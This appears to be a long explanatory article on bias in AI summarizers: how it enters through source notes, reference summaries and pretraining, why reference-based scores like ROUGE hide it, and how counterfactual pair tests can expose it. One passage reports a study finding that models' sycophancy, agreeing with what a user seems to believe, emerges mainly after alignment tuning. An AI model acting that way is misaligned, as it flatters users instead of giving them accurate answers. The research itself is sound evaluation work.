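Real models may amplify the gap much less than this, or even remove it. Suppose that half the notes describe severe pain and half describe mild pain. When the pain is severe, editors mention it in 90 per cent of summaries about men and 70 per cent of those about women. When it is mild, they mention it in 30 per cent and 10 per cent. The averages are still 60 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women. But a model that always chooses the more likely option mentions severe pain for everyone and mild pain for no one, so it treats men and women alike. Such a model amplifies the gap only where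 the editors' rates for the two groups fall on opposite sides of 50 per cent.

Generating summaries word by word can make a model leave pain out for men too. The 60 per cent of men's summaries that mention pain might begin in three different ways, each used in 20 per cent of the total, while the other 40 per cent all begin with the same phrase. A model that picks the most likely opening will then start with that phrase and produce a summary that doesn't mention pain.

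The model may also never imitate the editors perfectly. If it gave men and women the same 50 per cent chance, its expected loss would be only 0.020 above the minimum, a tiny part of the loss on a whole summary. With a small dataset or a short training run, the model might not learn such a weak pattern. But if it already associated men with physical complaints before fine-tuning, it can end up with a wider gap than its editors had.

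### Four routes into a summary

That last possibility matters because references are only one of several influences on a summary. Bias can arrive by four routes:

- The source may be slanted. If a nurse never recorded a woman's pain, an accurate summary of the nurse's note will omit it as well.
- The reference summaries may be slanted, and the model may have learned the slant from them during fine-tuning.
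- The general text used in pretraining may have given the model an association that it carries into the summary.
- The model may invent a detail that the source doesn't support, and what it invents may depend on the group concerned.

The source route is hard to separate from the others in everyday use. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries of news were generally less slanted than the articles. But when neutral articles came from left-leaning outlets, 6 per cent of the summaries leaned left and almost none leaned right. When neutral articles came from right-leaning outlets, 9 per cent of the summaries leaned right and 1 per cent leaned left. The outlet's identity may have influenced the summarizers, or the articles may have differed in ways that the "neutral" label missed.

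*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles in random order, so a balanced summary would have drawn about a third of its content from each. Gemma-3 models with 4 and 27 billion parameters produced summaries with 63 and 66 per cent right-leaning content, while smaller Qwen2.5 models produced summaries with 44 to 54 per cent left-leaning content. All the models received the same kind of balanced input, so the difference between families probably comes from how their developers built and trained them. The test can't identify which stage of training was responsible.

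Invention overlaps with the other routes. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), which separates bias in the input from bias added by the summarizer, found that gender bias often occurred alongside invented details. References can encourage invention, because training a model to imitate the summaries in a dataset such as XSum rewards it for adding details that the article doesn't contain. Pretraining may then determine which details the model adds.

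Bommasani and Cardie (2020), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Summarization Datasets*, expressed the idea of several influences as an inequality:

I(S; M) ≤ I(S; T) + I(S; P) + I(S; A)

Here S is an understanding of the summarization task, M is the trained model, T is the summarization training data, P is the pretraining data and A is the model's architecture. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality therefore limits the information a model can contain about summarizing to what the training data, pretraining data and architecture together contribute.

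The proof has two steps. First, the model depends only on those three inputs, so it can't contain more information about the task than they do jointly. Bommasani and Cardie then replace the joint information with the sum of the three separate amounts. This second step is guaranteed only if the three inputs are independent of one another once the task is fixed. Otherwise, two inputs can provide more information together than separately, like a locked file and its password.

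Bommasani and Cardie argued that the architecture contributes almost nothing and that the summarization data probably contribute most, which would make the references crucial. They added that GPT-3, then new, might prove them wrong about pretraining, and later general-purpose models largely did. The inequality also concerns knowledge of the task, so it limits how good a model can be but does not predict how biased it will be. It still shows that a fault in a model's summaries need not come from the references.

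### A bias traced back to pretraining

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough attempt to trace a bias into summaries, in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people of 15 nationalities. In each paragraph, they replaced the person's name with the name of someone from another country and left everything else unchanged, including the stated nationality. They used 400 altered paragraphs for each pair of countries.

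In one example, the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name was replaced with Naoki Tsukahara, but the paragraph still described him as an athlete from France and a French champion. The model BART, fine-tuned on XSum, wrote that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo "to a Japanese father and French mother".

Ladhak and colleagues counted an error whenever the summary gave the nationality that went with the new name instead of the one in the text. The table gives the percentage of summaries with such an error, by the region of the inserted name. All four models learned to summarize from XSum:

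| Model | American | European | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all parameters fine-tuned | 2.8 | 13.1 | 27.1 | 3.7 |
| BART, small added module fine-tuned | 2.1 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 1.4 |
| BART, last layer fine-tuned | 0.7 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 1.0 |
| PEGASUS | 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

Asian names produced the most errors in every row. Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from elsewhere, in case the models had memorized the real people from Wikipedia. The error rates were 26 per cent for Chinese names and 32 per cent for Vietnamese names, compared with 4 per cent for German and 2 per cent for French, so memorization of particular people doesn't explain the pattern.

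To find out whether the associations existed before fine-tuning, they had the pretrained models complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" with a country. BART named the expected country for 71 per cent of Asian names, 55 per cent of European names, 35 per cent of African names and 14 per cent of American names. Across nationalities, this accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the error rate in summaries, for both BART and PEGASUS. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two lists were in exactly the same order.)

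BART made fewer of these errors when Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned it on CNN/DailyMail or New York Times abstracts instead of XSum, but the errors correlated even more strongly with the pretrained associations, at 0.91 and 0.94. The simplest reading is that fine-tuning affected how often the model added an unsupported nationality, while pretraining affected whose nationality it got wrong. Part of the improvement came from copying, because models trained on those two datasets reuse more of the source's wording and so invent less. PEGASUS probably did better than BART for the same reason.

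Fine-tuning fewer of the model's parameters also reduced the errors. The overall rate fell from 12.9 per cent with full fine-tuning to 6.7 per cent with the small added module and 4.6 per cent with only the last layer. ROUGE-L fell slightly with the added module, from 36.4 to 35.1, while last-layer training lowered it to 32.6 and made the model copy more. The same regions had the highest error rates with each method, which fits Ladhak and colleagues' statement that the distribution of errors across nationalities remained essentially the same. But the rate for Asian names went from about twice the European rate with full fine-tuning to almost four times with last-layer training.

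This is good evidence that pretraining matters, but it is correlational, because nobody pretrained BART again on different text to see whether the errors changed. The associations may also have innocent causes. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that Korean or Vietnamese names may indicate one country more reliably than Swahili names do, since several countries share Swahili. That could explain a strong association, but a summarizer that contradicts the phrase "an athlete from France" in its source is still making an error.

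### Pretraining or fine-tuning data?

If pretraining dominates, correcting the references will achieve little. Research on other tasks gives conflicting answers.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. It recognized surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". Reducing the pretrained model's association between pronouns and occupations barely affected this ratio. The makeup of the fine-tuning data was a much better predictor of the ratio. When an occupation's share of "she" biographies was 10 per cent higher, the model's success rate on women relative to men was about 6.5 per cent higher.

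Yet when Steed and colleagues evened out the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the model's biases hardly changed. They argue that resampling changes the number of each kind of biography but not the contexts in which the words appear. The care agency has the same problem, because it already holds equal numbers of notes about men and women, and the bias is in how editors summarize them.

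Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached the opposite conclusion, that pretraining shapes a model's biases more than fine-tuning does. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when the same odds appear as a survival rate instead of a death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. Models with the same pretraining then had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, which has a maximum of 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, by fine-tuning data 0.028 and at random 0.014. All three scores are low, so even pretraining left much of the variation unexplained.

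A third result again points to later training as the source. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied cases where a cue in the prompt sways a model's answer, such as when the model agrees with what the user seems to believe. Most of the pretrained models were rarely swayed. The tendency appeared mainly after alignment tuning, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and suit its users.

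These studies examine different biases, which need not have the same origin. Itzhak and colleagues also swapped two general-purpose datasets that were not designed to have opposite slants, so their result leaves open what happens when thousands of references share a consistent slant on the very task the model is learning.

### An experiment that would isolate the references

To measure how much bias a model learns from the reference summaries alone, researchers would train the same model on the same sources with the same settings and change only the references. Comparing models trained on XSum and CNN/DailyMail doesn't isolate this effect, because the articles differ as well as the summaries.

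With 10,000 pairs of case notes like the agency's, the experiment could use three sets of references:

| References | Mention pain: men | Mention pain: women |
|---|---|---|
| Biased against women | 60% | 40% |
| Even | 50% | 50% |
| Biased against men | 40% | 60% |

Half the summaries in each of the three sets mention pain, and the researchers would keep length and style the same across sets. They would then train a copy of the model on each set and have the copies summarize new pairs of notes. If the references were the only influence and the copies imitated them perfectly, sampled summaries would have gaps of 20, 0 and −20 points. If pretraining added 5 points in favour of men, the gaps would be 25, 5 and −15. The gap in the copy trained on even references would measure the effect of pretraining, and the differences between the copies would measure the effect of the references.

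Each version would need several training runs. Itzhak and colleagues found that some bias scores changed substantially when they repeated the same fine-tuning with a different random starting point, so researchers who train each version only once could mistake chance for an effect. They should also test more than one decoding rule, since the same probabilities can produce very different gaps.

### How close published studies come

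No one seems to have published this experiment for group bias in summaries, so the direct evidence that reference summaries pass this bias to the model is weak. But the mathematics gives a strong reason to expect it, and a different fault in references had a large effect in an experiment.

*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) used notes from hospital stays as sources and, as references, the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened to the patient. By the researchers' criteria, the notes did not fully support 59 per cent of the reference sentences. One reference named two cough medicines that did not appear in the matching passages of the notes. The researchers trained a model to rewrite the unsupported sentences, then trained the same summarizer separately on the original and the rewritten references.

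When the model was trained on the original references, 36.8 per cent of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and similar items in its summaries had no support in the notes, compared with 3.8 per cent when it was trained on the most cautiously rewritten references. The cautious rewriting also raised the share of the references' supported items that the summaries covered, from 48.2 to 54.0 per cent. A clinician rated ten summaries from a model trained on a freer rewriting. Their consistency with the notes scored 3.5 out of 5, up from 1.5, but their coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7.

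Changing the references thus greatly changed the model's behaviour. But the fault was obvious and affected most of the sentences, whereas a 20-point difference between men and women is too subtle to see in any one summary. The same study also tested a lighter remedy, which excluded the unsupported items from the training loss but kept the rest of each sentence. This was not nearly enough, as the rate of unsupported items fell only to 33.8 per cent.

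Other researchers have fine-tuned models on deliberately slanted text:

- *TL;DR* (2021) trained a summarizer on text from Vox and Breitbart so that it would select liberal or conservative summaries of the same articles. This is the nearest to slanted references, but the training text was the outlets' own writing and the slant was the aim.
- *BiasGym* (2025) used 500 short paragraphs that expressed a chosen bias to train a single new vocabulary item, with the rest of the model frozen. Prompts containing that item then drew out the bias consistently.
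- *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) shifted the political stance of four models by fine-tuning them on one topic at a time. Its concern is that such a shift spreads to topics outside the training data, which would matter if editors are slanted on only a few subjects.
- *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) used preference training on news articles labelled left, centre or right to produce left-leaning versions of news stories.

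These studies show that fine-tuning can give a model a slant, sometimes with very little text. They used concentrated, intentional bias, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of an ordinary newsroom's habits. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) attributes the left-leaning results of several summarization models on a political questionnaire to fine-tuning on ordinary news from left-wing outlets, such as CNN and the Guardian. This explanation is a guess, since the study did not train the same models on other outlets for comparison.

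Imitating editors may even reduce some kinds of slant. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined 15,499 summaries of XSum articles by 27 systems. They counted a summary as framed if it promoted a particular interpretation. For example, one model turned a plain report about mislabelled meat in South Africa into "a growing scandal". Three language models labelled the summaries, and the researchers adjusted the results using an expert's labels for 320 summaries. Models fine-tuned on XSum's human-written references had framing rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without that training. Many large general-purpose models framed more often than the BBC journalists who wrote the references.

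The fine-tuned models may have learned from the journalists to frame less. They may also have had less room to frame anything, because XSum's reference summaries are single sentences. Framed texts in the study averaged 147 words, and unframed texts averaged 83. The labels record whether a summary was framed but not which side it favoured, so a model could frame less often than its base version and still favour the same side every time it framed.

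## Why scoring against the same summaries hides the bias

A developer who suspects that a summarizer has learned the bias of the editors who wrote its training summaries would normally test it on sources outside its training data. But the reference summaries for those sources usually come from the same editors, or similar ones, and may well have the same bias.

### Scoring the care agency's summarizers

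Suppose the care agency, whose editors mention pain in 60 per cent of summaries about men and 40 per cent of those about women, tests four summarizers on its 200 notes. It counts how often each one agrees with the editor about whether to mention pain:

| Summarizer | Agreement, men | Agreement, women | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions pain for everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Mentions pain for no one | 40% | 60% | 50% |
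| Mentions pain for men only | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mentions pain at random, at the editors' rates | 52% | 52% | 52% |

The summarizer that mentions pain for every man and no woman scores highest, although its behaviour is the most unfair possible. Its expected score is 60 per cent, the highest possible for a summarizer that can tell the notes apart only by sex. The correct summarizer, which mentions pain for everyone, ties with one that never mentions it.

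Comparing the scores for men and women makes the problem worse. The men-only summarizer matches the editors equally often for both, so it appears unbiased, while the correct summarizer appears to work 20 percentage points better for men.

ROUGE ranks the two summarizers in the same order, but with a smaller difference. Suppose every reference and every generated summary is either "The patient has pain and lives alone" or "The patient lives alone". A summary that matches its reference gets a ROUGE-1 F1 score of 1, and one that doesn't gets 0.73. The men-only summarizer then averages 0.89 and the correct one 0.86.

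The difference almost disappears in longer summaries. If the mention of pain adds three words to 50 others that match the reference exactly, the two systems average 0.988 and 0.985. A developer would think they perform about equally well, although one never reports a woman's pain.

### Biased test labels in classification

The clearest research on this problem is on classification, where a model labels each case, for example as "qualified" or "not qualified" for a job. Many studies have found that making a classifier fairer makes it less accurate. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) showed that this trade-off can come from biased test labels.

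To show this, they needed cases with both a correct label and a biased one, which real datasets rarely have. They generated some datasets themselves. For others, they used COMPAS, a collection of criminal justice records from Florida, and treated its labels for whether each person reoffended within two years as correct. They then made a second, biased set of labels by adding errors that depended on the person's group. All the classifiers of interest learned from the biased labels, but some also had a constraint that pushed them to give both groups the positive label at the same rate.

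When Wick and colleagues tested against the biased labels, the fairer classifiers sometimes did worse than the one trained without a fairness constraint, as earlier studies had found. When they tested against the correct labels, the fairer classifiers did better, and their advantage grew as the labels became more biased.

A classifier that guesses at random is fair but inaccurate, so this result isn't true by definition. It depends on an assumption that Wick and colleagues call "we're all equal", which is that the correct labels are unrelated to group. When they used COMPAS data that broke this assumption, the fairness constraint reduced accuracy even against the correct labels when label bias was small, and improved it only once the bias was large enough.

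In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) found a similar reversal without simulating the bias. They used 856 school records that included both the pupil's actual result and a human prediction of it, which they assumed was more biased. They trained classifiers on the predictions, using various methods to make the classifiers fairer. The methods that balanced fairness and accuracy better when tested against the predictions did worse when tested against the actual results. The dataset is small, and the actual results may be biased too, but the choice of test labels changed which methods looked best.

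### From labels to free text

Writing a summary involves many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to mention pain, and the argument about biased labels applies to each of them. The "we're all equal" assumption holds for the agency's notes because the notes in each pair are identical apart from the person's sex. It often fails for ordinary sources. For example, if the men in a hospital have more pain than the women, a fair summarizer should mention pain more often for men.

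Researchers also can't list every correct summary of a note, because two good summaries can differ in many ways. They therefore can't simply repeat Wick and colleagues' test with an unbiased answer for every source.

Image segmentation is a closer comparison than classification. A segmentation model outlines an object in an image, such as a tumour in a scan. Researchers often score the outline with Dice, which is twice the number of pixels inside both the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the number inside the model's outline plus the number inside the reference outline. ROUGE-1 F1 is the same calculation with words instead of pixels.

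In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) studied breast scans that had both expert outlines and machine-made ones. The machine-made outlines were less accurate for younger patients. They scored one model against both sets. Its Dice score was 0.040 lower for the youngest group than for the oldest against the expert outlines, and 0.056 lower against the machine-made ones. The machine-made outlines therefore exaggerated the real gap by 40 per cent.

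Flawed references can also hide a gap. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, took a collection of 30,000 face images and deliberately shrank the outlines for some of the women. They trained models on these altered outlines and measured how much better each model did on men than on women:

| Share of women's outlines altered | Gap measured against altered outlines | True gap |
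|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

The measured gap shrank slightly while the true gap tripled. Anyone who had only the altered outlines would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer. A summarization team that compares ROUGE scores for men and women has the same problem, because the gap in scores may be larger or smaller than the gap in how well the model serves them.

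### Why balanced references are not enough

If one group of editors is slanted, a developer might add reference summaries from editors with the opposite slant. This stops the score from favouring one side, but it doesn't make balanced summaries score higher than slanted ones.

Imagine a debate about a new tax in which the left makes two points and the right makes two others. Each point takes five words, and no word appears in more than one point. A left-leaning editor's reference contains the left's two points, and a right-leaning editor's contains the right's. The ROUGE-1 scores for three ten-word summaries would be:

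| Summary | Left-leaning reference | Right-leaning reference | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of the left's points | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Both of the right's points | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One point from each side | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When a summary replaces a point from one side with a point from the other, its score rises against one reference as much as it falls against the other. A one-sided summary and an even one therefore get the same average score. *References Matter* notes that researchers with several references sometimes take the highest score instead of the average. In this example, the even summary would then score half as high as either one-sided summary.

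In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) found much the same with real tweets. They chose 50 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, of which 17 favoured the Democrats, 17 favoured the Republicans and 16 were neutral. To make the reference summaries, 15 left-leaning and 15 right-leaning crowdworkers each picked the 15 tweets they considered most important, without writing any new text.

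Shandilya and colleagues then used an algorithm to build 15-tweet summaries with a chosen number of tweets from each side. A summary with 12 pro-Republican, no pro-Democratic and three neutral tweets got nearly the same average ROUGE-1 score as one with six tweets from each side and three neutral tweets.

Six other people rated each summary's fairness, listed the distinct opinions in the 50 tweets, and rated how well each summary represented each opinion. Shandilya and colleagues turned these ratings into a measure of opinion bias using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A summary is biased by this measure if it represents some opinions much better than others. The researchers repeated the exercise with tweets about the MeToo movement, half by men and half by women, using selections by five men and five women as references.

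The table shows how strongly the two scores correlated with the raters' judgements:

| Set of summaries | Number of summaries | ROUGE-1 and share of raters who chose "very fair" | Opinion bias and share who chose "very unfair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election, three neutral tweets | 7 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Election, five neutral tweets | 6 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MeToo | 8 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Shandilya and colleagues conclude that ROUGE can't capture the unfairness that readers perceive, and that their own measure is more reliable. The correlations only weakly support this. With so few summaries, neither the ROUGE correlations nor the 0.74 is statistically distinguishable from zero. The same six people supplied both the fairness judgements and the opinion ratings, so the two should agree to some extent. The near-equal scores for the 12-to-0 and 6-to-6 summaries are better evidence, because they match what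 the arithmetic predicts.

The MeToo tweets also show a limit of asking readers to judge summaries. The raters' judgements did not correlate with how many tweets in a summary were by men or women. The raters saw only the text, apparently couldn't tell who had written it, and mostly judged whether the summary represented the range of opinions. A summarizer could leave out most of the women's tweets without readers noticing.

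### How the choice of references changes the ranking

When each source has only one reference, a system's test score depends partly on which editor wrote that reference. Jørgensen and Søgaard found that one system's scores varied with the demographic group of the writers. *References Matter* examined whether changing the references also changes which system scores highest.

The researchers used three datasets with several human summaries per source. They picked one reference at random for each source, ranked the systems by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. They then calculated the Kendall correlation, a type of rank correlation, between pairs of rankings. The table gives the averages:

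| Score | News, 20 systems | Twelve genres, 4 systems | Very short news summaries, 4 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

BLEU, like ROUGE, counts shared word sequences. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word. BLEURT, like BERTScore, uses a language model, but BLEURT's model is trained on human ratings.

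A correlation of 0.51 means that two sets of references rank about a quarter of all pairs of systems in opposite orders. A researcher who finds that one summarizer beats another on ROUGE-1 might therefore have found the reverse with different, equally plausible references. BLEURT was the steadiest score on the first two datasets. BERTScore was steady on the first but not on the second, although results based on only four systems are less reliable. All the scores were fairly steady on the third dataset, perhaps because its summaries were limited to 75 characters.

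Using more references generally helped. When researchers took the highest ROUGE score on the news dataset, they needed five to ten references to make ROUGE about as steady as BERTScore was with one. Averaging the ROUGE scores gave steadier rankings than taking the highest.

But a steady ranking can still be wrong, because drawing different references shows how much editors differ from one another, not whether they share a bias. If the care agency repeatedly collected a new set of 200 summaries from its editors, the men-only summarizer would agree with more of them than the correct summarizer would in about 97 of 100 sets. Its lead would look reliable because the editors' bias is consistent. The language models that BERTScore and BLEURT rely on may also have learned their own biases.

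### When the references are worse than the summaries

Scoring against references assumes that a summary is better the more closely it resembles them. That assumption fails when the references are worse than the summaries. In their study of news summarization, Zhang and colleagues had people rate XSum's references alongside summaries by several models:

| Summaries of XSum articles | Faithful to the article | Relevance (out of 5) |
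|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | 37% | 3.00 |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned | 57% | 3.85 |
| Largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 model | 97% | 4.28 |

The references did worst on both measures, partly because some of them contain facts that aren't in the article. A model that avoids unsupported facts won't match such a reference. Among the systems Zhang and colleagues tested, those with higher ROUGE-L scores on XSum tended to be slightly less faithful, with a Kendall correlation of −0.27.

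The CNN/DailyMail references were better but still below the strongest model, with 84 per cent rated faithful compared with 99 per cent of the model's summaries. ROUGE-L also ranked the fine-tuned models above general-purpose models that readers found at least as relevant. *References Matter* found a similar weakness when it scored the original CNN/DailyMail bullets against ten newer human summaries of each article. With one exception, the bullets scored lower than every system on the metrics that count shared word sequences.

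Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to produce new summaries of XSum articles. When these were used as references, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness became much more positive. Better references can therefore fix this fault, but the researchers already knew what to look for. A difference in how editors treat men and women is harder to spot than an invented fact, and the freelance writers might have the same bias.

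### Treating an editor's roundup as neutral

Some researchers make the editor's judgement part of the definition of bias. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, wanted to generate neutral summaries of political news. They used AllSides, a US website that puts articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side, with a short roundup by its editors. They collected 3,564 sets of three articles and treated the roundup for each set as the neutral summary a model should produce.

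To measure how slanted a model's summary is, they compare it with the roundup in three steps:

1. Remove every word of the summary that also appears in the roundup.
2. Keep only those remaining words that a published word list rates as clearly positive or clearly negative.
3. Add up these words' arousal scores, which indicate how emotionally intense they are.

Removing the roundup's words makes sense because negative words can be accurate. "Riot" may be the right description of an event, and a neutral report of a terrorist attack will contain many negative words. If the roundup calls an event a riot, the model can do so without penalty.

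To check the measure, Lee and colleagues showed people from outside the US 50 pairs of summaries and asked which was more biased. The measure agreed with the majority 80 per cent of the time. They also calculated ROUGE-1 recall against the same roundups:

| System | Slant (lower is better) | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, trained to summarize several news articles | 7.51 | 44.4% |
| LexRank, which copies representative sentences | 4.76 | 39.1% |
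| BART, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 3.32 | 35.6% |
| BART, trained on the roundups | 2.85 | 35.1% |
| NeuS-Title, which writes a neutral headline first | 2.53 | 36.1% |

PEGASUS had the highest recall and about three times the slant of NeuS-Title. In one case, LexRank's whole summary came from a right-leaning article that began "Democrats are desperate to take down President Donald Trump". Longer summaries tend to have both higher recall and more slant, which may explain some of the pattern. Even so, these results show that a system can do well on ROUGE and badly on neutrality when the same editor's text is the standard for both.

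The slant measure doesn't penalize models for using an emotive word that the AllSides editor chose carelessly, but it may penalize a model for choosing a different emotive word, even if that word is more accurate. The score also doesn't show which side a summary favours or detect omissions. A summary that left out everything one party said, but used unemotional language, would score close to zero, the best possible result.

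Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no journalist's editorial judgement is completely free of bias. They describe their aim as a comprehensive summary of different political views, not a gold standard of neutrality. They also suggest using the source articles instead of the roundup to check whether a model has added its own slant. This would avoid relying on the editor, but the model could then use any loaded word from the sources without penalty.

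In *How the AllSides News Team Uses AI* (2025), chief executive John Gable and editor-in-chief Henry Brechter explain that editors now occasionally start a roundup from a draft by AllSides' own AI tools, then check and revise it before publication. AllSides discloses this in a line added to those roundups. The dataset that Lee and colleagues built is older than this policy, but anyone who collects roundups now will need to look for that line.

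If a model helped produce the references, a test may partly measure whether one model agrees with another. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) reports this problem in the segmentation of neck scans. Its model got a Dice score of about 0.97 against another model's outlines but only about 0.89 against experts' outlines. The machine-made references also reduced the gap between age groups but made it statistically significant, because they removed much of the random variation in the scores. No human revised those references, whereas the AllSides editors revise their drafts, so the effect on roundups could be much smaller.

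### The case for keeping references

Despite these problems, reference summaries are practical. Once someone has written them, a developer can score thousands of AI summaries against them in minutes, with little computing power and at almost no cost. The scoring adapts easily to other languages, and another team can repeat it exactly. This repeatability matters especially when a team changes a model often and wants to know whether the latest version has broken something.

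References also help detect omissions. If a hospital summarizer returned only a patient's name and age, a check for false statements would find nothing wrong, but the summary would share very little with a doctor's reference and get a low recall score. Zhang and colleagues' results on CNN/DailyMail support this advantage. The table gives the Kendall correlation between each automatic score and readers' ratings of relevance:

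| Score | Uses a reference? | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | Yes | 0.81 |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.72 |
| BLANC | No | 0.50 |
| QAFactEval | No | 0.35 |
| SummaC | No | 0.26 |

The three reference-free scores mainly measure whether a summary is faithful to its source, so they are poor proxies for whether it includes the right things. Other proxies may do better.

ROUGE can also separate models when the difference is large enough. Among the general-purpose models, Zhang and colleagues found that a ROUGE-L difference of more than 0.05 usually corresponded to a real difference in readers' ratings. But in the care agency's 50-word summaries, leaving out every woman's pain changes the average ROUGE-1 score by only 0.003, and the score goes up rather than down.

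## Testing a summarizer by changing who the text is about

The summarizer that mentioned pain for every man and no woman scored highest against the care agency's reference summaries. A developer could expose this bias by giving the summarizer a counterfactual pair, two notes that are identical except for the person's sex, and comparing the summaries. This test needs no reference summary, so a biased editor can't distort it. But the developer still has to decide which texts to alter and which differences between summaries matter, and estimate how many of those differences are due to chance.

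### Counterfactual fairness

The idea behind the test comes from research on automated decisions, such as setting insurance premiums. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, a system is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

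for every possible output y and every alternative value a′. Here A is an attribute such as sex, a is the person's actual sex, X is everything else observed about the person, and Ŷ is the system's output. The expression A←a′ means changing the person's sex to a′ and working out everything that would follow from the change.

That last part makes the definition stricter than it looks. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer can't observe how aggressively people drive, but it might charge more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, although they don't drive more aggressively or have more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer changed only the race on a customer's form, the premium would stay the same. But if the customer had really belonged to another group, he might have bought a blue car and paid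 less, so the pricing is unfair.

If a nurse wrote less about a woman's pain because she was a woman, changing only the words that give the patient's sex will produce a note with just as little about a man's pain, and the test won't detect the nurse's bias. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone who applies counterfactual fairness must first choose which alternative world to compare with the real one. A world in which the rest of the note stays the same is a reasonable choice for testing a summarizer, because the summarizer's job is to condense the note it receives.

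Two summaries of the same note usually differ in wording, and most of the differences are harmless. Researchers therefore rely on proxies for meaning. Sentiment analysis uses a model to score how positive or negative each sentence is. Topic counts add up the words from a prepared list, such as words about physical health, and word counts compare how often each individual word appears. None of these fully captures meaning. For example, "she has pain" and "she has no pain" contain the same number of words about pain.

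### How to run the test

The test has six steps:

1. Choose texts in which the attribute should make no difference to the summary.
2. Change the attribute wherever it appears, and nothing else.
3. Check that the two versions match, and that the measuring tools give them the same score.
4. Summarize both versions with the same settings, preferably several times.
5. Compare what the summaries include and how they word it.
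6. Work out how much difference chance would produce, and allow for the number of comparisons.

Some texts can't be used in this kind of test because they stop making sense when the person is changed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of how language models prioritize emergency patients, left 22 case descriptions out of its pairs because they involved pregnancy or complaints such as ovarian or prostate problems. Changing the patient's sex would have made these cases medically impossible.

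The second step is harder than replacing "she" with "he", because a first name also indicates sex, and often race. *EQUITRIAGE* changed the name and the stated sex together in its main test, then changed each separately. In one version Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, became a man but kept her name. In another she was renamed Aaliyah, which the researchers had also listed as a name for Black women. The change from Keisha to Aaliyah is a control. If it alters the output as much as a change of sex does, the model may be reacting to any change of name rather than to sex.

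The evidence of bias is the direction of the differences between paired summaries, not their number, because most language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a fair summarizer mentions pain in half of its summaries, whatever the person's sex. Over 100 pairs, its two summaries will differ about 50 times, with about 25 pairs mentioning only the man's pain and 25 only the woman's. A summarizer that follows the care agency's editors, mentioning pain in 60 per cent of summaries about men and 40 per cent of those about women, will produce about 52 differing pairs, but 36 of them will mention only the man's pain and 16 only the woman's. A fair summarizer would produce a split that uneven less than once in 100 tests.

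Even without this randomness, almost any change in the input may change a model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions to the language model DeepSeek-R1, then swapped the patient's gender. The model changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1 per cent of the time. The model was therefore probably reacting mostly to the change in wording rather than to the patient's gender.

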